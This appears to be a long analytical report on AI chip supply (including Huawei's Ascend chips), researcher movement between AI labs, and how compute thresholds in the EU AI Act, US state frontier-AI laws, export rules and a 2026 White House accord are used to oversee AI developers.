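The best recent evidence that Huawei's chips work well comes from DeepSeek. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 hardware already handles substantial traffic from users of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Over two hours, half of all requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and the model produced about 138 tokens a second for each user. The requests were long, averaging 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of that text, so the chips had less work to do.

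These results concern running a finished model. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and Li reports that Nvidia still dominates training. But running models is a large part of the business, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950 chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Koh. DeepSeek's software also works with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it can use either company's hardware.

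Memory may limit how many chips Huawei can make. No Chinese company yet produces high-bandwidth memory in large volumes, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships its own high-bandwidth memory but hasn't said who manufactures it. If Huawei is drawing on a stockpile, its chip output could stall, but a new Chinese supplier would let it keep growing.

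Huawei now plans to have its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Analysts cited in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, expect Chinese designers to take nearly all of their home market.

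China is further from replacing ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that hadn't yet produced a working chip.

| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wennink, 2023: China eventually develops its own advanced chipmaking machines | None | Not so far. It has a prototype |
| Huang, 2023: China builds its own chips if it can't buy American ones | None | Partly right. Huawei leads in China, but makes too few chips to replace what China can't buy |
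| Kessler, 2025: Huawei makes at most 200,000 advanced AI chips | End of 2025 | Probably wrong, though Huawei's sales included parts made by TSMC |

Unlike Google's chips, Huawei's spread chipmaking beyond TSMC, because Huawei now relies on factories in China. Huawei accounted for 6% of the chips sold in 2025, but a smaller share of the computing power, because its chips are slower than Nvidia's best.

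## Talent: predictions that departing researchers would spread the lead

A new AI company can rent the same chips as the leaders, but it also has to know how to use them. Developers publish little about how they train their best models, so the people who did the work hold much of that knowledge and take it with them when they change jobs. Some forecasters therefore expected the leaders' advantage to spread to other companies as their researchers joined rivals or started their own.

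### What a researcher takes along

Researchers in China call this knowledge a recipe, according to the technology publication 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. A recipe covers the model's size, the mix of training data, the order of the training stages, many small tricks and what didn't work. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or even 100 million (about $14 million), so a recruit who can rule out a few bad ideas may save a company far more than their salary.

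The article gives two examples. Zhou Chang, who had worked on Alibaba's image and video models, joined ByteDance in 2024, and ByteDance's image and video models soon improved. A main contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5 moved to Moonshot and worked on Kimi K3's programming skills, an area where Z.ai was strong. Some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews, so a company can learn from people it never hires. One headhunter thought only about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training run.

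In the "no moat" memo, Luke Sernau argued that Google couldn't rely on secrecy while its researchers kept leaving for rivals, because they took what they knew with them. California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and immediately join Anthropic. Trade-secret law still forbids taking confidential files, but it is hard to prove that someone used an idea they remembered. Non-competes are easier to enforce in Britain, where Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff from joining competitors for up to a year.

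Secrecy can also drive researchers away. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months so that competitors couldn't use them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that departures increased around the same time, and that analysts think the new rules made the company less attractive to people who want to publish.

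### Anthropic's late arrival

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. That October, the State of AI Report predicted that within a year Anthropic would publish work on the level of GPT or AlphaGo and become a "third pole" of research into artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). In 2022 the report commented "Not yet" and graded the prediction a miss.

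Anthropic had already trained the first version of Claude by then, as TIME later reported, but didn't release it until March 2023. A year later, its Claude 3 Opus was competing with GPT-4 for first place. In December 2026, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on the index Raschka used.

The forecast is wrong under the scoring rule because it came true about 17 months late. It would have been right with a three-year deadline. It also named the right company out of many start-ups, which was probably harder than getting the year right.

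A strict grader might still object, because the forecast was about publications and Anthropic rose mainly by selling models. Anthropic's best-known early paper, on training a model to follow written principles, appeared two months after the deadline, and people can disagree about whether it is on the level of AlphaGo.

The 2021 report also predicted that a new AGI company would form with large backing and a focus on one sector. It counted this prediction as correct, citing Adept, a company co-founded by inventors of the transformer to build AI that could operate software. Two years later, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and part of his team.

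### Other companies that leavers founded

| Company | Where the founders had worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others | Close to the frontier in July 2026 |
| Mistral | Google DeepMind and Meta | Still independent, but behind the frontier |
| Inflection | Google DeepMind and others | Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 |
| Adept | Google and OpenAI | Amazon hired its leaders in 2024 |
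| Character.AI | Google | Google rehired its founders in 2024 |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | Lost four co-founders within a year |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | Valued at $5.1 billion in 2026, too new to judge |
| Discovery Loop | Google | Founded in August 2026, too new to judge |

In three of these cases, a large company ended up with the people who had set out to compete with it. Noam Shazeer, another inventor of the transformer, left Google in 2021 after it wouldn't release a chatbot he had helped build. He co-founded Character.AI, and Google brought him back in a deal worth about $2.7 billion, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Less than two years later, he left for OpenAI.

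Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. Lilian Weng, one of her co-founders, resigned on 27 July 2026 and said she was exhausted. Two days later, reports said she was joining OpenAI, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and moved to Meta that August, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

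Google plans to invest in Discovery Loop, which its long-time chief scientist Jeff Dean founded with several colleagues, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). So a company can keep some stake in the work of researchers who leave.

The table includes only well-known companies, and many others have presumably failed without anyone noticing. It therefore probably overstates how successful new companies usually are.

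### Meta tries to buy a lead

After Llama 4 disappointed, Meta tried to catch up by hiring its rivals' researchers. In a memo to staff on 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named 11 recruits (Fortune, 2025). Seven had helped build OpenAI's models, two came from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a start-up that makes talking assistants. Zuckerberg expected the next generation of Meta's models "to get to the frontier in the next year or so".

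Sam Altman said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. IT168's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026) reports that Meta's technology chief and some of the recruits disputed this, and that OpenAI's research chief compared the hiring to a burglary. Meta hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as part of its investment in that company, and he now leads Meta's AI work. Meta had also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, but was turned down. According to 智能涌现, Zuckerberg took home-made soup to an OpenAI researcher he wanted to hire.

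The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a big improvement in nine months.

In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave the next version 51 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5, 60. By November the gap between Meta's Muse Wonder and Anthropic's best model had grown to 21 points. Artificial Analysis changed its index between the two dates, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, and the November figure leaves out Muse Wonder Full.

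Zuckerberg's forecast was partly right. Meta got close to the frontier in about a year but didn't stay close. The hiring probably helped, but Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new hires.

A recruit's knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI in June 2025 knew its methods as of that month, and OpenAI kept working on them. Meta also has to keep the people it hires. It hired Andrew Tulloch, who was among the best-paid employees in the industry, from Thinking Machines, but he left in September 2026, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

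### Where leavers go

Many researchers who leave a leading AI company join another leader, so their know-how spreads less widely than if most had joined smaller companies. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Nolan reports that 60% of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%).

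Zeki also reported that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one it lost in mid-2023, but only about two for each one it lost in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 5.7 to one for OpenAI and 22 to one for Anthropic.

This ratio depends on how fast a company grows as well as how many people leave. Suppose two companies start a year with 1,000 researchers and each loses 100 of them. One grows by 27%, DeepMind's average rate, so it hires 370 people, or 3.7 per departure. The other grows by 152%, Anthropic's rate, so it hires 1,620, or about 16 per departure. Growth could therefore explain much of the difference between DeepMind and Anthropic, even if their staff were equally likely to leave.

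In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger group. They searched about 535 million employment records for moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They counted a move as AI-related if the title or description of the job the person left contained any of 213 terms.

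AI hiring became more concentrated over those years but remained less concentrated than hiring for other jobs. The top tenth of companies received 55.8% of the people who moved in 2010 and 73% in 2022, while the share for other jobs stayed near 83%. Companies that had already hired a lot also found it slightly easier to hire more. In the United States, a company with twice as many past AI hires as another attracted about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other jobs.

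A small group of companies at the centre of the network took a growing share of the talent, but the group's membership changed more often than in other kinds of hiring. Li and colleagues ranked each company by how many people it attracted and by how highly ranked those people's previous employers were. In the United States, an average of 27% of the companies in the top tenth dropped out of it each year, compared with under 10% for other jobs.

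Some of the increase in concentration may come from the measurement method. The calculation includes only companies that hired at least one person. When AI moves are rare, most of them have hired just one or two people, which makes hiring look evenly spread. As moves become more common, the biggest recruiters stand out more, even if no company has become more attractive.

The study also provides little evidence about frontier AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly traded, and the data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The definition of an AI job is so broad that Walmart and General Motors rank among the ten most central American companies in the network. Companies that became more central later gained about 10% in value relative to similar ones, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that better prospects may have attracted both the staff and the investors.

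Ordinary AI skills have spread widely. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) found that 2,189 of 3,502 listed American companies hired AI staff between 2010 and 2023, from almost 16,000 employers. Few of those hires would have known how to train a frontier model.

### DeepSeek's home-trained researchers

DeepSeek got close to the frontier without hiring many people from the leading American AI companies. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution looked up the careers of about 200 authors of DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever studied or worked at an American institution.

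DeepSeek's know-how must therefore have come mostly from other sources, such as published papers, open models and its own experiments. Secrets can spread through departing staff, but a rival can evidently come close without them. Experienced people may still be important, because DeepSeek had been building up its own experienced staff since 2023. IT168 reports that Z.ai has recruited algorithm specialists from DeepSeek, which planned in June 2026 to at least double every department.

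### Who has led since 2016

No single index covers the whole decade, so the earlier entries in this table are a matter of judgement.

| Period | Leaders | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Google, including DeepMind | AlphaGo, the transformer, BERT |
| 2019–2022 | OpenAI and Google | GPT-3, AlphaFold 2, ChatGPT |
| 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 |
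| 2025 | OpenAI and Google | GPT-5, Gemini 3 |
| 2026 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Claude Fable 5, Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 |

Only three companies appear, and former employees of an earlier leader helped to found two of them. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Departing researchers therefore helped to displace the leaders, as the forecasters expected, although Google and OpenAI are still near the top.

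The number of companies in front has grown much less. For most of the time since late 2022, one or two companies at a time held the top of the index, according to Artificial Analysis. But in the summer of 2026, the number of companies with a model scoring above 50 rose from two to six in about six weeks, as SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Former employees of the leading companies had helped found SpaceXAI and had joined Meta in large numbers, but their departures can't explain the rise of Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

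Google wasn't among the six. Its Gemini 3 had been the best model in late 2025, but by August 2026 its models were behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese developer, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left Google within two days in June, and Dean and several others left in August.

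Much of Google's decline came before the departures, so they can't fully explain it. Engineers at DeepMind told Nolan that the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google gave too little priority to programming. They said people left partly because they were frustrated at being behind, and also because they hoped to get rich by acquiring shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

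Google recovered on 28 October, when its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 by August, so the people who had left may deserve some of the credit, and the full effect of losing them may not be visible until a later model.

| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2021: Anthropic becomes a third pole of AGI research | October 2022 | Wrong. It got there by about March 2024 |
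| State of AI Report, 2021: a well-funded AGI company forms with a focus on one sector | October 2022 | Right, though Amazon later hired Adept's leaders |
| Sernau, 2023: Google can't keep its secrets while researchers leave for rivals | None | Partly right. Know-how does leave, but Google regained first place |
| Zuckerberg, 2025: Meta reaches the frontier "in the next year or so" | About mid-2026 | Partly right. It came close, then fell back |

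The newcomers that succeeded also had a lot of money and computing power. Microsoft put another $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, and that September Anthropic secured up to $4 billion from Amazon, one of its chip suppliers. Elon Musk could pay for xAI's data centres, and DeepSeek had the chips its parent hedge fund had bought.

Money and talent weren't always enough, though. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and had a DeepMind co-founder in charge, yet within a year most of its staff were working for Microsoft. Its chatbot had brought in little revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had paying customers who helped fund their next models.

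## How governments use concentrated computing power to oversee AI developers

Several governments have built their oversight of AI developers partly around compute, because chips are physical objects that somebody has to buy, house and power. Officials can't learn much about which companies might be building dangerous AI by counting researchers, who change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Methods and open-weight models are even harder to control once published.

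### Why compute is easier to govern than data or talent

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that four properties make compute a good point of control.

Computing power is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, usually in very large buildings. In 2023, only about 140 data centres worldwide were as big as the kind Microsoft used to train GPT-4, according to one estimate. Epoch AI later estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus from satellite images and company documents.

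Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Meta could not stop others from using its LLaMA weights after they leaked in 2023. Sastry and colleagues give an example from the 1970s, when the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable in a way that talent is not. Officials can count chips, look up how fast they are, and estimate how much compute went into training a model, such as the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B.

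The supply chain for advanced AI chips is concentrated in a few companies. Nearly all of these chips depend on ASML's machines and most come from TSMC's factories, so a government that can influence those companies can influence almost the whole supply.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties, and rated data, algorithms and talent no better than medium on any of them. These ratings are their own judgements and apply to industrial-scale computing. A single copy of a finished model can run on little hardware, which makes its use hard to detect. This is one reason Sastry and colleagues want governments to oversee training as well as use. They accept that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and that heavy-handed monitoring could expose private data or give governments too much power. They recommend exempting small-scale computing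 from oversight.

### Three uses of compute, and what each relies on

Governments can use compute to see who is training what, decide who gets chips, and enforce limits. Each use depends on some part of the industry staying concentrated, but not always the same part.

The simplest way for a government to learn who is training which models is to require developers to report it. This works best when there are few frontier developers, because officials have to know whom to ask and then read the answers. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A government could instead require cloud companies to report any customer who rents enough chips for a large run. That would identify developers who didn't report their own runs, however many there were, as long as large data centres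 had few owners. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international register of AI chips, which would be easiest to run if only a few chip makers had to record their sales.

A government can influence who gets chips by restricting exports, as the United States does. Export controls work only if there are few chip makers and the governments imposing the controls can enforce them on every one. Otherwise, a buyer who can't get chips from one maker will go to another. A government can also give computing power away. California's SB 53 created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Such a cluster depends more on funding than on there being few chip makers.

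Governments could enforce rules through hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that can connect to only a limited number of others, so that nobody can combine them for an enormous training run. Another idea is to require several parties to agree before a risky run can start. Chip makers would have to build in most of these controls, so the approach depends on there being few chip makers. A regulator could also order cloud companies to cut off a developer that broke the rules, but this would work only if the developer couldn't easily find another large data centre.

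These ideas are at very different stages, and Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which were desirable. Europe and the American states rely on fines, which require a developer that officials can identify and take to court, but not concentrated hardware.

### Europe's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. Finally, it must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

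These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Revenue affects the size of a fine, but a company with no customers has the same duties as Google if its model passes the threshold. A developer whose model passes can still argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute.

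### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher than the European one. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, is above both, and the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴, was below both.

California acted first, passing the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) in 2025. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. Because affiliates' revenue counts, these duties can apply to a subsidiary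 with no sales of its own.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Every frontier developer | Publishes a report on each new frontier model | The same | The same |
| Only those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | The same | The same, and hire an independent auditor every year |

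Frontier developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours.

New York's RAISE Act changed a good deal after the governor first signed it in December 2025. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the original version applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute to train.

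Lawmakers then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final law also uses California's definition of a covered model, which doesn't mention distillation.

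The change from a spending test to a revenue test matters most for start-ups with rich investors and few customers. A start-up that spends $300 million training frontier models and earns $10 million would have been a large developer under the first version of New York's law but isn't one now. It still has the basic duties because its models exceed the compute threshold.

New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

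Illinois went further by requiring large developers to get outside audits of their compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the annual audits start in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. Lawyers have given different dates for when the law itself takes effect. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says 2028, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says January 2027, with the audits and certain other duties starting a year later. The 2028 date fits the main duties of large developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* also says the duty to publish a safety framework starts in 2028.

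Crowell & Moring's lawyers read these states' laws as covering any frontier developer whose models are accessible to people there, even if the developer has no office in the state. In practice, that includes nearly every major frontier developer in the world, though the states may have trouble collecting a fine from a company in Beijing.

### Chip exports after the 2025 and 2026 changes

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips under a worldwide system of tiers, and it added controls on the weights of some models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In January 2026, it also began to consider case by case some applications to sell China chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which it had previously presumed it would refuse.

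A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States still controls chip exports but no longer has an export category for model weights.

Under the older controls, a Chinese company that couldn't import the best chips could still rent them in another country. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the new rule would stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on chip exports.

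An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

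By frontier standards, 760 H100s is a small number of chips. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, they would need about five months to repeat that training run, 15 months to reach Europe's threshold, and nearly 13 years to reach the American states' threshold. The export rule can therefore affect a Chinese developer long before that developer would count as a frontier developer in California.

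The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks smugglers are likely to divert them. It exempts many sales to American-owned companies in those countries. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Private companies must do much of the checking. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Factories must also presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips, and the new rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise when the chips' designer isn't approved. Because there are so few advanced factories, this gives the government a useful checkpoint. Data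 centres are more numerous, and those abroad may be harder to inspect.

### An agreement with six companies

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. The accord sets no compute or revenue threshold. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee everything.

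The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump told reporters it was morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, so the voluntary ones should come first. But the accord carries no penalty beyond embarrassment, while Illinois's law allows fines for companies that ignore it.

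The six include the companies behind the best closed models, but no Chinese developer.

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the government chooses which models to review by compute, revenue or something else.

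Most of these rules use compute somewhere, but they depend on different things staying concentrated.

| Rule | What brings a company under it | What has to stay concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Dangerous abilities, in models that take a lot of compute to train |
| Three states, basic duties | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, at ten times the compute |
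| Three states, extra duties | The same, plus revenue over $500 million | Dangerous models, at companies with large sales |
| American chip export rules | The chip's performance, its destination, and who will use it | Chip making and large data centres, among companies the US can influence |
| White House accord | A signature | Frontier development, among the six companies |

### How the tests treat one small company

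Suppose an American start-up called Larkfield downloads an open-weight model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It uses another 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train the model to find and exploit software flaws, and the resulting model does this better than any other on the market. Larkfield earns $40 million a year and sells to customers in Europe, California, New York and Illinois.

None of the three states' frontier laws would apply to Larkfield. Its own training comes to a twentieth of their compute threshold, and adding the original developer's compute still leaves the total under half the threshold.

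Starting from a larger open model probably wouldn't change this. California counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning when deciding whether a model is a frontier model, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute to train one. If the open model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, Larkfield's version could be a frontier model without Larkfield being a frontier developer.

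Europe's law comes closer to covering Larkfield, because the open model it started from took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. But the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and Larkfield used an eighth. The original developer still has systemic-risk duties for the model it published, but it may not know that Larkfield exists.

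Larkfield is an American company that hasn't signed the White House accord, and the new rule on data centres isn't aimed at American customers. It would still have to obey ordinary laws, such as those against hacking, but these frontier rules wouldn't require it to test its model, publish a safety plan or tell any government what it had made.

Small changes to the example give different results.

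| What Larkfield does | Revenue | Europe's systemic-risk duties | Duties in the three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 × 10²⁴ operations to the open model | $40 million | No | None |
| Adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to the open model | $40 million | Yes | None |
| Trains its own model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations | $40 million | Yes | Basic duties, such as a report on the model |
| Trains its own model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations | $600 million | Yes | Basic duties, a safety framework and, in Illinois, annual audits |
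| Adds 5 × 10²⁴ operations to the open model | $600 million | No | None |

Earning fifteen times as much makes no difference in the last row, because the states consider a company's revenue only if its training has passed the compute threshold.

If Larkfield had a Chinese parent company, the export rule would apply but might not require a licence. At DeepSeek's training speed, 760 H100s could do all of Larkfield's training in under eight months. If Larkfield rented slightly fewer than 760 from a data centre in Japan with no other Chinese customers, the data centre would stay below the threshold.

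## Which forms of compute-based oversight the record supports

Larkfield's model falls outside the frontier rules because those rules mostly apply to whoever trains the largest models. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a government wants to know what the first developer of a dangerous capability has built or to keep everyone else from acquiring that capability. Compute is a good predictor of who will develop it first, but controlling compute does much less to stop others from developing it later.

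### What each kind of erosion does to oversight

Reaching a given level of capability now takes much less compute, as many forecasters expected. Requiring the leading companies to report still works, because somebody has to train the first model with a new ability, and that usually takes a lot of compute. Controls on who gets chips lose much more of their effect. The 760 H100 chips that bring a data centre under America's new export rule would need nearly 13 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If methods improved tenfold a year, the same chips could reach the same capability in under seven weeks two years later. A built-in limit on how many chips can work together would become less effective for the same reason.

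The lag between closed and open models had fallen to a few months by early 2025 and has changed little since, so officials have to work quickly. The deadlines for reporting a critical incident, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, are well under three months. Illinois requires audits only once a year, and between audits open models could match everything the auditor had examined. An order to withdraw a dangerous model would also achieve little once people could download an equivalent.

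Only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have led since 2016, but other companies can join the group just behind them within weeks, as several did in the summer of 2026. A compute test covers these newcomers automatically, whereas a list of companies, such as the signatories of the White House accord, has to be updated to include them. Neither approach helps much with enforcement against a newcomer based in Beijing.

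Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated, so a government can still ask a few cloud companies who is renting enough chips for a large training run. Tracking new chips is also practical while TSMC makes so many of them, though it no longer makes Huawei's.

| Use of compute | Watching the first developer | Keeping the capability from others |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report their largest training runs | Well supported, because the biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first | Little help once weights are public |
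| Cloud companies report their largest customers | Well supported, because few companies own most of the hardware | Helps only while copying the capability takes a large run |
| Export controls | Little bearing on American developers | At best a delay, since Chinese models have averaged seven months behind |
| Limits built into chips | Possible while few companies make the chips | Weakens as the capability gets cheaper |

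### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. If efficiency improves a-fold a year, the compute needed for that capability falls to a tenth, which is Europe's threshold, after

years = ln 10 / ln a

The same calculation applies to Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and released in July 2025. The compute needed to match it has to fall fivefold to reach the states' threshold of 10²⁶.

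| Efficiency gain a year | Time for 10²⁶ to fall to 10²⁵ | When matching Grok 4 takes less than 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | End of December 2026 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | March 2026 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | End of November 2025 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the compute needed to train a new model as good as Grok 4 would drop below the threshold just before New York's and Illinois's laws take effect. At the speed and price DeepSeek reported for V3, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same capability would cost $17 million a year later and $1.7 million the year after that, which many universities could afford.

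A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because developers keep training bigger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶. Officials would then receive more reports each year, many on models far behind the frontier, while the law would not cover new models that had the dangerous capability it was meant to catch but were trained with compute below the threshold.

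*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives reasons to move the compute threshold in either direction. Better methods are a reason to lower it, because less compute then produces the same danger. Reasons to raise it include evidence that models above the threshold are fairly harmless, and the burden on small developers who can now afford to train such models. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack.

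No single compute threshold can follow both the frontier and a fixed capability. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold that follows it would rise from 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a threshold that follows a fixed capability would fall to 10²⁴ over the same period, leaving the two 2,500-fold apart.

Raising the threshold suits a government that wants to monitor the first company to develop a capability, because it keeps the number of regulated companies manageable. Lowering the threshold keeps an old capability under the rules for longer, but after three years of tenfold annual reductions, the rules would cover training runs that cost $170,000. These would include the small-scale computing that Sastry and colleagues wanted to exempt.

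Compute thresholds have to change quickly, whether they rise or fall. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators revise thresholds themselves, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

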